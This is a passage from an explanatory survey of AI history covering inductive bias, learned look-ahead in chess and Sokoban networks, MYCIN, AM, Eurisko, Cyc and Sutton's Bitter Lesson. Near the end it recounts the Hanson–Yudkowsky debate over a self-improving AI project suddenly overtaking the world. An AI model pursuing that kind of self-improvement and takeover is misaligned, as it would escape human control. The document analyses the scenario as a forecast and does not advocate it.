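For each kind of position the learner has not seen, two of the rules that fit the data predict a win and two predict a loss, so a vote among them would tie. Seeing a third kind of position would leave two rules, which would disagree about the fourth. With any number of features, as long as the learner considers every possible rule, exactly half of those that fit the data will predict a win for any new kind of position.

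When several generalizations fit the examples equally well, a learner needs something other than the data to choose between them. Tom Mitchell called this a bias in 1980. Gordon and desJardins quote a definition of it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the examples. An inductive bias can be a preference, such as ID3's preference for the smallest set of tests, or a limit on what the learner can express.

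A bias can also exclude the correct answer. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, observed that a learner with a fixed language for its rules cannot learn a concept that the language cannot describe. If the learner above could use only one fact at a time, it could never learn that White needs both advantages, however many games it saw.

Convolution is a bias of this kind, and it suits Go well because the rules are the same all over the board. Silver and colleagues acknowledged that their network was arguably less suited to chess, where a pawn can advance two squares only from its starting rank and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. The network still learned to play chess very well, so a poor fit can slow learning without preventing it. Since every learner has some bias, Marcus's disagreement with DeepMind is about how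 much structure to build in and how specific to make it.

### Discovering the learning rule

In all these programs, people also wrote the learning rule. For AlphaZero, this is the loss function above, which determines what the network should predict and how its errors change its weights. Researchers have tried to make machines learn this rule too. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) describes a learning rule that was trained on very simple tasks and also worked on Atari games, though not yet as well as the best hand-written rules.

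Five years later, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) reported in *Nature* a discovered rule that matched or beat the leading hand-designed ones on several sets of tasks. They replaced the written loss function with a second neural network, the meta-network, which uses a learning program's predictions and rewards to determine how the program should change. The programs also make extra predictions with no assigned meaning, so the meta-network can determine how they are used.

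The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first learning rule is random too. Many programs use this rule at once, each in its own game. The researchers then measure how well the programs play after learning and calculate how a small change to the meta-network's weights would have affected that performance. They adjust the weights to improve it and repeat the process. Each round resembles the training step of the toy chess program, except that the meta-network's weights control how other programs learn.

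The team used 57 Atari games to discover one rule, Disco57, which also worked well on two other collections of tasks that were not used to discover it. They then added those collections to the training and discovered a second rule, Disco103, which they tested on further unfamiliar games, including the puzzle game Sokoban. Rules discovered from more tasks, and more varied ones, worked better. Some of the extra predictions anticipated large rewards, although the team had not specified that they should.

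People chose the games, and so decided which experiences shaped the rule, and the games' scores defined success. People also designed the meta-network and the programs that learned from it, and wrote the fixed procedure that adjusted the meta-network. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, 2026) searches for learning rules written as program code, with a language model proposing the variations. The researchers left some standard mechanisms out of the search to encourage unfamiliar rules, and that choice is also a hand-supplied bias.

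## Search procedures that form during training

During training, a network can develop a look-ahead procedure that nobody wrote, so scoring is not the only part of a system that can be learned. AlphaZero and its relatives all relied on a tree search that people wrote, but researchers have found evidence of learned search in a chess network and in networks that play a box-pushing puzzle.

### Chess without a written search

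Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network can play chess without a separate search program. They took 10 million games played by people on Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these estimates. The largest had 270 million weights. To choose a move, a short program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

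The network plays chess without searching, but a search produced every label it was trained on. It did more than memorise those labels, since it solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles and only 1.33% of their starting positions had appeared in its training data.

The network earned its 2895 rating on Lichess against people, but reached only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because people resign lost games that a program would play on, the two groups rarely play each other, and programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. In a separate tournament between programs, the network was rated 2299 and the version of Stockfish that had labelled its data was rated 2711. By the Elo formula, the network would average about 0.09 points per game against that version of Stockfish.

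Ruoss and colleagues called this grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" because online ratings are much higher than face-to-face ratings, and nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

The network also had help from Stockfish in positions it was winning easily. Stockfish had labelled every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or ten, so the network could not distinguish a quick win from a slow one. It sometimes switched between winning plans and risked a draw. The team therefore had Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever they all scored above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed.

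Later networks are stronger and need less computation. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network for Leela Chess Zero that rates 2374 on the same scale when it runs once per move, with about a fiftieth of the arithmetic. This network also learned from a search, since Leela's tree search chose the moves in its training games.

These results show how well the networks play but not how they choose their moves. Training might have produced a huge collection of patterns that usually point to good moves, or a procedure that works out the consequences of a move.

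### Probes and activation patching

To tell these apart, researchers have to look at activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. Leela's transformers suit this work because they keep a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. In every layer, parts called attention heads copy information between squares. Each head calculates 4,096 numbers (64 × 64), one for each pair of squares, to set how much information passes from one to the other. The final score of a move depends only on the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.

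Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million weights. They removed the tree search and looked for signs of future moves in the activations. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. They counted each side's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

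The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. Easy puzzles would have been less useful because a network might solve them by recognising a familiar pattern.

Activation patching tests whether the network uses a particular piece of information. The researchers run the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board, where moving or removing a piece has made the winning move wrong. They then run the original puzzle again, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If the probability of the right move falls from $p$ to $p'$, they measure the damage as

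$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}$$

which is the reduction in log odds. Replacing the activations in layer 10 for the square where the third move lands caused an average reduction of 1.88, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The researchers also patched each of the other squares, leaving out the altered square and the one where the first move lands. Even the most damaging of these in each puzzle caused an average reduction of only 0.55.

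One attention head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. When Jenner and colleagues set the attention weight between those two squares to zero, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a rook. In the example, cutting the connections out of h4 in the rook heads should hide that a rook there gives checkmate. Such cuts reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles where the solution continued beyond the third move. The same cuts in heads for other pieces had little effect.

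A probe tests whether information is present at all. It is a small model trained to predict something, in this case the third move's square, from the activations. If $h_y$ is the list for square $y$ and $h_1$ is the list for the square where the first move lands, the probe gives each square the score

$$s(y) = (Uh_y)\cdot(Vh_1)$$

and predicts the square with the highest score. Training sets the numbers in the tables $U$ and $V$. The probe was right 92% of the time. A probe might succeed by solving the puzzle itself, so the team trained others on a copy of the network with random weights. Those were right only 15% of the time, so most of the information came from Leela's training.

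The probe shows that the network holds information about a later move, and the patching results show that its choice of first move depends on that information, which a probe alone cannot establish. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not work out the procedure that produces the information.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes detected information about both, though accuracy for the seventh was low. Cruz also selected 609 puzzles with two good lines of play to which the network gave about equal probability. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other. This suggests that the network compares alternatives, which is closer to search than following a single line.

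Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found something similar in a newer Leela network. They broke its calculations into small components and identified the 100 that most affected each of its top two moves. The two sets overlapped by only 7% on average, so the network seems to evaluate candidate moves largely in parallel, whereas a programmed minimax search usually evaluates them one after another.

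### Solutions that the final layers discard

A network's internal look-ahead does not necessarily determine the move it plays. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports a study of the network Jenner and colleagues had used. For each layer, the researchers read off the move the network would have played if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, a middle layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 hard puzzles that the network solved.

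The look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's square had the same kind of effect as before, and a probe identified that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The difference came in the last layers, which shifted towards safe moves. Most of the solutions gave up material, and in 68% of cases the network replaced the solution with a quiet move.

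To test whether this preference for safety caused the errors, the researchers changed the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved, so the preference is useful in some positions. It presumably formed because safe moves are usually good in ordinary games.

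When the researchers ran Leela's written search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move an average of 93% of its visits. Training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the solution, so the training target did not cause the forgetting. Such positions were probably too rare to appear in the data.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

The chess networks learned from the results of hand-written searches, so they may have acquired look-ahead only by imitating those searches. The puzzle game Sokoban can be used to test whether a network learns to look ahead without a search to imitate. The player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible.

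*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned Sokoban from rewards alone. Its designers gave it no search code and no separate part for predicting the result of a move. The network runs the same three layers three times before each step and carries its activations forward to the next step, so it can build on earlier calculations.

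Bush and colleagues said that a system plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses the results to choose what to do. They looked for plans with probes that examined one square at a time. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Each probe had only 160 weights, 32 for each answer, yet it did far better than a similar probe that was given only the board.

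When the researchers drew the predicted directions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Early in a game, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, a method called bidirectional search. This can save a lot of work because each half covers only part of the distance. In some puzzles, the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

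The team then changed the network's plans in puzzles they had designed with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's numbers for "never" to the activations on the short route, and its numbers for the correct direction to the activations at the start of the long one. The network took the long route in up to 98.8% of attempts when they changed the player's route, and in up to 80.6% when they changed a box's route. Adding random numbers of a similar size in the same layer worked in only 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively.

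Bush and colleagues also gave the network extra computing time by making the player stand still for five steps. This allowed 15 more passes through the network's layers, and the plans became more accurate over those passes. The extra time began to help the network solve more puzzles at about the point in training when the probes began to find reliable plans.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes much of the mechanism in another network of the same design. Each of the network's three layers holds 32 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number per square. Of the 96 channels, 59 store routes. For example, a high number in a "right" channel means a box on that square will be pushed right.

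The network builds a route in several stages:

1. Some weights place the first marks next to boxes and targets.
2. Others extend a mark by one square in the same direction, forward from a box or backward from a target. Weaker weights start a turn, so a route tends to go straight until something blocks it.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop the route from growing. These numbers can also spread back along a blocked route and erase it, which leaves room for another.
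4. If two directions compete on the same square, each reduces the other until only the stronger remains.

To check which channels mattered, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 route channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Because there were more route channels, the team also erased a random 37 of them, which still cut the share by 41.3%.

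The researchers used this explanation to devise a repair. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and long routes faded before they were complete. After they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a puzzle on a 40 × 40 board.

### Heuristics or an algorithm

All these measurements could be accurate even if the chess network doesn't search. It might have learned many heuristics, rules of thumb that each work in certain positions. One could apply to positions where a knight sacrifice on g6 prepares a rook checkmate on h4, and activate the network's representations of both squares together. A probe would then find h4, and disrupting h4 would make the knight move less likely, even though the network had never worked through the moves in order. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* cites research by Nikankin and colleagues showing that networks can do arithmetic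 using a collection of heuristics instead of a general method.

The experiments with the rook heads count against the simplest version of this view, because the network's choice depended on what the rook could do after it reached its new square. Cruz also found that the head in layer 12 responded to the same pattern of captures whether the pattern began at the first move or later in the line, which suggests that the network reuses a mechanism.

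Other results fit the sceptical view better. Cruz found that different heads mattered in different kinds of puzzle, and that some kinds did not depend strongly on any single head. Lin and colleagues describe a position where White's queen can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%. When they removed a white pawn on g2 that had no obvious connection with the checkmate, the probability rose to 91.7%. A procedure that tried each move and looked for checkmate would have found the mate with or without the g2 pawn.

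Cruz concluded that the evidence cannot settle whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns. Jenner and colleagues deliberately picked puzzles where look-ahead was likely, so their results do not show how often the network uses it in an ordinary game. Skill at puzzles can also differ from skill at playing full games. Miłosz and colleagues trained one version of a Leela network only on puzzles, and it became better at them but lost about 260 Elo in playing strength.

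The case for an algorithm is much stronger in Sokoban. Researchers have identified the weights that extend a route, stop it and choose between alternatives, and the same weights do this on every part of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks that they trained separately. Each part is as simple as a heuristic, such as "if a box is going right on this square, mark the next square too." Many small rules can make up a search when they work on each other's results, so finding heuristics in a network does not rule out an algorithm. Nobody has yet shown how the parts found in chess networks work together.

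The Sokoban results also show that probes can be misleading. Taufeeque and colleagues could change the network's next action in 53% of cases by intervening on the channels for the player's route, but in only 21% by using a probe's version of the same information. The probe had picked up some activations that correlated with the plan but did not affect it.

### What can be known about each kind of search

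Researchers have to experiment on each network to find the limits of a search it has learned, and they may miss some of what the search does. With a hand-written search, a programmer can read the limits from the code.

| | Plain minimax | Leela's networks without tree search | Sokoban networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Depth** | Set by the programmer or the clock | Signs of look-ahead to the seventh move, weak by then | Whole routes, extended over several passes |
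| **Stopping rule** | Stops at the set depth or time | Always runs every layer once | Three passes per step, with more if the player waits |
| **Forced win** | Certain to find it within the depth searched | No guarantee | No guarantee |

A checkmate in five takes nine moves as Jenner counts them, five by the winner and four by the opponent. A minimax search that examines every line to that depth must find it, and alpha-beta pruning keeps this guarantee. Practical engines also skip lines that merely look unpromising, which weakens the guarantee, but more search time can make up for it. In Ruoss and colleagues' tests, Stockfish solved 99.8% of the puzzles with 50 milliseconds for each legal move and all of them with 1.5 seconds per position.

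Lin and colleagues measured how often the newer Leela network finds forced checkmates without a tree search:

| Checkmate in | 1 move | 2 moves | 3 moves | 4 moves | 5 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Puzzles solved** | 99.6% | 97.0% | 89.0% | 77.6% | 70.7% |

The network missed about 80 of 20,000 checkmates in one move. A few lines of code would have found them by trying every legal move. Miłosz and colleagues trained the same network further by having it play itself without a search, which raised its accuracy on checkmates in four moves from 77% to 81%. But it still does the same amount of arithmetic in every position, so nobody can make it compute for longer on a hard one.

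The Sokoban networks can get more time to plan by pausing before they act. Taufeeque and colleagues note that a network often does this for a few steps, and that its plan changes faster during these pauses. Nobody programmed the pauses, which slightly reduce the network's reward. Showing the network the first board ten times before it acted raised the share of puzzles it solved by 4.7%.

A hand-written search program can give a chess network more time to work on a position. With enough search, the full Leela engine solved the puzzles that its network had solved in earlier layers but got wrong in its final output. It had to search longer to find these solutions because the final layer favors safe moves.

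## Facts and rules written down by people

The networks that find chess moves and Sokoban routes store what they have learned in weights, and researchers have to run experiments to find out what those weights do. In a knowledge base, people write facts and rules directly in a formal language, and a separate program called an inference engine draws conclusions from them. This was a leading approach to AI outside games in the 1970s and 1980s.

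### A rule in MYCIN

MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, advised physicians on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. It had about 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* works through one of them: if a bacterium is gram-negative (the result of a staining test), rod-shaped and aerobic, then there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the class Enterobacteriaceae.

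The 0.8 is a certainty factor chosen by the expert who supplied the rule, on a scale from −1 for definitely false to 1 for definitely true. The findings have certainty factors too, because a physician may be unsure of a test result. Suppose MYCIN has 1.0 for gram-negative, 0.8 for rod-shaped and 0.6 for aerobic. It takes the lowest of these, 0.6, as the certainty of the whole condition and multiplies it by the rule's 0.8, which gives the conclusion a certainty of 0.48.

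If a second rule supports the same conclusion, MYCIN combines the two by the formula

$$Z = X + Y(1 - X)$$

where $X$ is the certainty so far and $Y$ is what the new rule contributes. With $Y$ = 0.5, the certainty rises from 0.48 to 0.74. More supporting rules bring it closer to 1 but never past it.

MYCIN's search is programmed, like Shannon's, but it goes through rules instead of moves. It starts from a goal and works backward to find the rules it needs. Its top rule calls for treatment if the patient has an organism that requires therapy. To check this, MYCIN looks up the rules that can establish it, one of which depends on whether the organism is causing significant disease. Another rule says that an organism is probably significant if it came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule can determine where a sample came from, so MYCIN prompts the physician for this information.

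MYCIN can print the rules it used, so a physician can ask for its reasons. In an example from van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, a user asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus. The program replies with a rule that could have identified streptococcus and shows that one of its conditions, that the organism be round, was not met.

The rules omit some of the reasoning behind them. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, some certainty factors came from published statistics, but most combined how likely a conclusion was with how much it mattered. One rule suggests treating burn patients for the bacterium *Pseudomonas* and leaves out several other organisms that also infect burns. *Pseudomonas* infections are often fatal and resist most common antibiotics, so the experts gave them extra weight, which means the rule's certainty factor is not simply a probability.

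### MYCIN compared with physicians

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, compared the program with physicians on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose the cases from hospital records. MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. Eight specialists from other institutions, who did not know that one prescriber was a computer, then rated these prescriptions and the treatment each patient had received.

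| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most raters (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment the patients received | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

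MYCIN led the best-rated specialist by two ratings out of 80, so the test shows that it could match the specialists at this task, not that it was better. Some of its prescriptions were rejected as a matter of opinion. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone. Four of the raters would have done the same, but the other four marked it unacceptable because they would have added a second drug. The physicians who had treated the patients also covered every treatable organism, but by prescribing heavily. In eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

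People had also examined the patients and put the findings into words before MYCIN began. Yu and colleagues attribute much of its success to the detail in its knowledge base, which drew on specialists' experience and hundreds of patient records from three hospitals. The knowledge came from cases, as a learning program's does, but people did the learning and wrote down the results. MYCIN never went into routine use.

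### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

To add a rule to MYCIN, a medical expert usually stated it in English and a programmer translated it into the programming language Lisp. Van Melle reports that experts often had trouble at first working backward from a goal, although some felt that writing rules made their own decisions more consistent.

Some of what the experts knew did not fit the format. One of them would ask about certain skin lesions only if he already suspected *Pseudomonas*, and finding the lesions would make him more confident. A rule for this would have the organism's identity as both a condition and a conclusion, which would have sent the program into an endless loop. The programmers had to add a procedure that held such rules back until the program had tried all the others.

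Researchers call this difficulty the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. In a 1983 passage reposted in *Doug Lenat* (2023), Douglas Lenat and John Seely Brown described it as the main obstacle to building large AI programs. Most work on it had gone into better tools for entering knowledge, but they thought finding a suitable notation was just as serious a problem.

Knowledge bases also tend to be brittle, which means they work well in the situations they were written for but can fail badly just outside them. Lenat's example was a skin-disease program that diagnosed measles when someone described a rusty car to it.

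MYCIN had a fault of its own in the way it combined rules. At first it kept one total for the evidence in favour of a conclusion and another for the evidence against, and subtracted the second from the first. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring the first total to 0.999. A single contrary rule with a certainty of 0.8 would then cut the result to 0.199. MYCIN treated anything at or below 0.2 as too weak to use, so one piece of evidence could cancel all the rest, and this occasionally led to wrong inferences. In about 1977, van Melle changed the formula for conflicting evidence to

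$$Z = \frac{X + Y}{1 - \min(|X|, |Y|)}$$

which gives more than 0.99 in the same case. Every rule involved could be medically sound and the answer could still be wrong, so an expert who checked the rules one at a time would not have found the problem.

The way an author divided knowledge into rules could change MYCIN's answer. Its format did not allow a rule such as "if A or B or C, then D", so authors wrote three rules instead. If each rule had a certainty factor of 0.5 and all three findings were definitely present, MYCIN combined them to get 0.875, whereas a single rule would have given 0.5. The team knew about this by the mid-1970s but left it alone because it caused no clear trouble. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* later showed that the original definition of a certainty factor was inconsistent with the formulas for combining them.

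### AM, Eurisko and their notation

If experts are slow to supply rules, a program might discover its own. Lenat tried this in 1976 with AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* reports that AM started with about a hundred concepts from set theory and 250 heuristics for choosing what to investigate. In an hour it rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts and theorems, including the natural numbers, arithmetic and the fact that every whole number above 1 has a unique factorisation into primes.

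AM developed the concept of number from a test for whether two lists are equal. In Lisp, two lists can be defined as equal if both are empty, or if their first items are equal and the rest of one list equals the rest of the other. AM found very few equal pairs, so it used one of its heuristics to generalize the test. Without the requirement that the first items be equal, the test just strips one item at a time from each list until they run out. The lists (a, b, c) and (x, y, z) now pass, because the new test checks only whether two lists have the same length, which leads easily to counting.

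In *EURISKO*, Lenat concluded that AM succeeded because Lisp is closely related to mathematics. AM made small changes to Lisp code, and a small change to the code for one useful mathematical concept often produced another. In a note on AM, Lenat (1982) called making and testing tiny Lisp programs a fundamental source of AM's power.

The best evidence for this explanation came when Lenat applied the same kinds of change to heuristics. Each heuristic was a large piece of Lisp code with no such relationship to its subject, and the changed versions were almost always useless or worse. For his next program, Eurisko, he therefore designed a notation that divided each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots, such as its conditions and actions. Small changes then usually produced something meaningful. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown argued that representation has a crucial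 role in forming theories, which would mean that the designer of the notation had already done part of the discovering.

Other researchers found AM hard to assess. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, complained that AM's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. Lenat acknowledged that his heuristics might be known mathematics in disguise, though he strongly believed they were not. Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies that would have explained its successes and failures. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, noted that no generation of automated mathematicians had followed AM, and gave Lenat credit for trying to explain why, which was unusual in AI at the time.

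Eurisko is best known for winning a national tournament of the space-battle game Traveller in 1981. It won again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. Each player had a trillion credits to design a fleet, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat added 146 concepts by hand to describe the game and gave Eurisko a starting fleet of 20 large ships. The program changed the fleet, simulated battles and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. Its final fleet had 96 ships, most of them small and armed with missiles.

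This is close to the variation and selection Ashby had described, and it produced ideas Lenat had not supplied. But after every 12 hours or so of computing, Lenat took part in the selection by deleting heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. He had also hoped Eurisko would improve its own control code, but its attempts always produced bugs.

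### Cyc

AM and Eurisko both made promising discoveries and then stopped making progress. Lenat decided that a program needs a large stock of common sense before it can learn much, and in 1984 he started a project called Cyc to write that knowledge down. Lenat (1995) gives examples of what Cyc had to contain: people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Books rarely state such facts because their writers assume that readers know them.

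One of Cyc's inferences came up in work for financial firms. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Cyc learned from an organisational chart that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier. It also held the general knowledge that people who sit next to each other know each other. In simplified notation, the rule and the fact are

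$$\text{SatNextTo}(x, y) \Rightarrow \text{Knows}(x, y)$$

$$\text{SatNextTo}(\text{Ana}, \text{Ben})$$

The inference engine substitutes Ana for $x$ and Ben for $y$, and concludes that Ana knows Ben. Other rules can use this conclusion. For example, if Ben works for a company and Ana bought its shares just before a takeover, a rule about insider dealing could mark the purchase as suspicious. An investigator can trace the suspicion back to the seating chart and decide whether the rule was reasonable in this case.

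In 1986, Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice as much. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the total after 40 years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or about 15,000 rules per person-year at just under $7 each. Lenat's higher estimate of the labour was about right, but the work did not produce the result he expected. For comparison, Turing's estimate for programming a conversational machine by hand works out at 3,000 person-years.

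Lenat had expected hand entry to be only the first stage. Once Cyc knew enough, it was supposed to learn by reading ordinary text and running its own experiments. *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) quotes Liu as saying that Lenat repeatedly predicted a breakthrough, but "it never came". The commercial work in 2016 also suggests that people still supplied the knowledge. For each customer, staff interviewed experts and went through documents, then entered what they learned into Cyc.

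Liu judges the project a failure and says the secrecy of Cycorp, the company behind it, made matters worse. That secrecy also makes Cyc hard to judge, because outsiders had little chance to test it. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called Cyc "a magnificent experiment" but never managed to use it himself. The customers' projects show that Cyc could do useful work on particular problems, but they aren't evidence of the general intelligence Lenat had set out to build.

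### The Bitter Lesson

In 2019, Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, published a short essay called *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge into their programs, which helps at first but later holds the programs back. In his view, the breakthrough eventually comes from general methods that can use more computing power, because the price of computing keeps falling. Nielsen, who replied to the essay as an interested outsider, quotes Sutton's conclusion that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run".

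Sutton named search and learning as the two general methods that improve with more computing. His argument therefore also favors a hand-written search, as long as it improves in this way and contains little built-in knowledge of the subject.

Sutton's strongest evidence from outside games was speech recognition. In the 1970s, some researchers built systems on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used statistical models that needed much more computation, and the statistical models won. Neural networks later replaced them, using even less built-in knowledge and more computation and data. Sutton described a similar change in computer vision, where researchers once programmed systems to search for edges or other chosen features. Machine translation changed in the same way. These cases are stronger evidence than chess because nobody can write down the rules of speech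 or vision as they can the rules of a board game.

Nielsen objected to Sutton's use of Deep Blue as a victory for search, because its thousands of hand-made features made it a victory for expert knowledge too. He guessed, without claiming evidence, that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997. He also argued that if general methods win only "ultimately", Sutton's lesson is no guide to what to build in the next five or ten years.

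Nielsen also gives examples from science. The physicist Kyle Cranmer told him that some particle physics problems are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable when people build the known symmetries into the network. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggested that Sutton's lesson applies mostly where people's knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. This would explain why Cyc and the early speech systems did badly while symmetries do well. A symmetry is exact and can be stated in one line, whereas common sense takes millions of entries, most with exceptions.

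Nielsen also pointed out that nobody uses deep learning in place of an operating system or a pocket calculator. Both still run on conventional code, although learned models now write much of it.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that learned systems still depend on human ingenuity, which has only moved elsewhere. People designed convolutional layers because they knew that an object stays the same when it moves across a picture, and people chose and labelled the training images. Brooks also objected to the cost of learning with so much computing. His argument fits what AlphaZero's designers had to supply, and it is also compatible with the more modest claim that detailed knowledge of a subject tends to lose its value as computing grows. Stockfish's developers deleted their hand-written evaluation in 2023 but were adding new hand-chosen inputs in 2025.

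In 2023, the year he died, Lenat wrote a defence of Cyc's approach with Gary Marcus. They argued that a trustworthy AI should be able to trace each conclusion step by step to the facts it started from, which language models could not reliably do. They proposed having Cyc check a language model's output and having the language model suggest new entries for Cyc. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus did not expect Cyc to replace language models, but thought that Cyc's goal of getting machines to reason about common sense still had to be met. A traceable argument is easier to check, but it can still start from a bad rule, such as one that assumes people who sit next to each other for a year must have spoken.

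Geometry provides a recent test of such a combination. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2 (2025) pairs a language model, which suggests extra points and lines to draw, with a hand-written engine, which makes and checks every deduction. It solved 42 of 50 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, while the engine alone solved 16. A few months later, a version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, including the geometry problem, by writing proofs in ordinary language without a symbolic engine. DeepMind's hybrid systems had solved four of six the year before. The problems were different, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it fits what Sutton would predict.

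### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the speed of progress

Where a system's knowledge comes from also affects how fast it can improve. A hand-written knowledge base grows faster when more people write it. At Cyc's average rate, doubling its 30 million entries would take another 2,000 person-years. A learning system is limited by its data, computing power and training method, and a better method can improve it without anyone writing more facts.

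The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the consequences in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson admired Cyc. He thought a mind's abilities depend mainly on a great deal of content, gathered slowly from many sources, and much less on clever new designs. He therefore expected AI to improve gradually, with many organisations contributing and sharing what they had, and thought it unlikely that one project would suddenly get far ahead of the rest.

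Yudkowsky thought Cyc's entries were mostly labels with little understanding behind them. He pointed out that human brains are built much like those of chimpanzees, yet people can do vastly more, so a modest improvement in design can have enormous effects. A good enough learning system could collect its own content and improve its own design. He thought this might happen so quickly that a single project would overtake the rest of the world.

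Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, since entering facts by hand never led to the learning that was supposed to follow. AlphaGo Zero's rapid improvement from random play also fits his view. Hanson replied in 2017 that one simple method can be enough for a narrow task like Go but not for the wide range of things people do.

Language models support part of each position. Their abilities depend on an enormous amount of text that people wrote over centuries, as Hanson would expect. But a general learning procedure absorbs that text in months without anyone translating it into rules, which is closer to what Yudkowsky predicted.

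Hanson's forecast of how AI would progress has so far been more accurate than Yudkowsky's. Language models improved over years of heavy spending, and several companies have stayed close to one another. Projects have also shared some content, as when Stockfish's developers trained their network on Leela's games. The sudden takeover that Yudkowsky warned of has not happened. But his argument depended on AI systems that improve their own design, and AI has only recently begun to do a substantial share of AI research, so the years since 2008 have hardly tested that part.

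## Language models: learned from text that people wrote and chose

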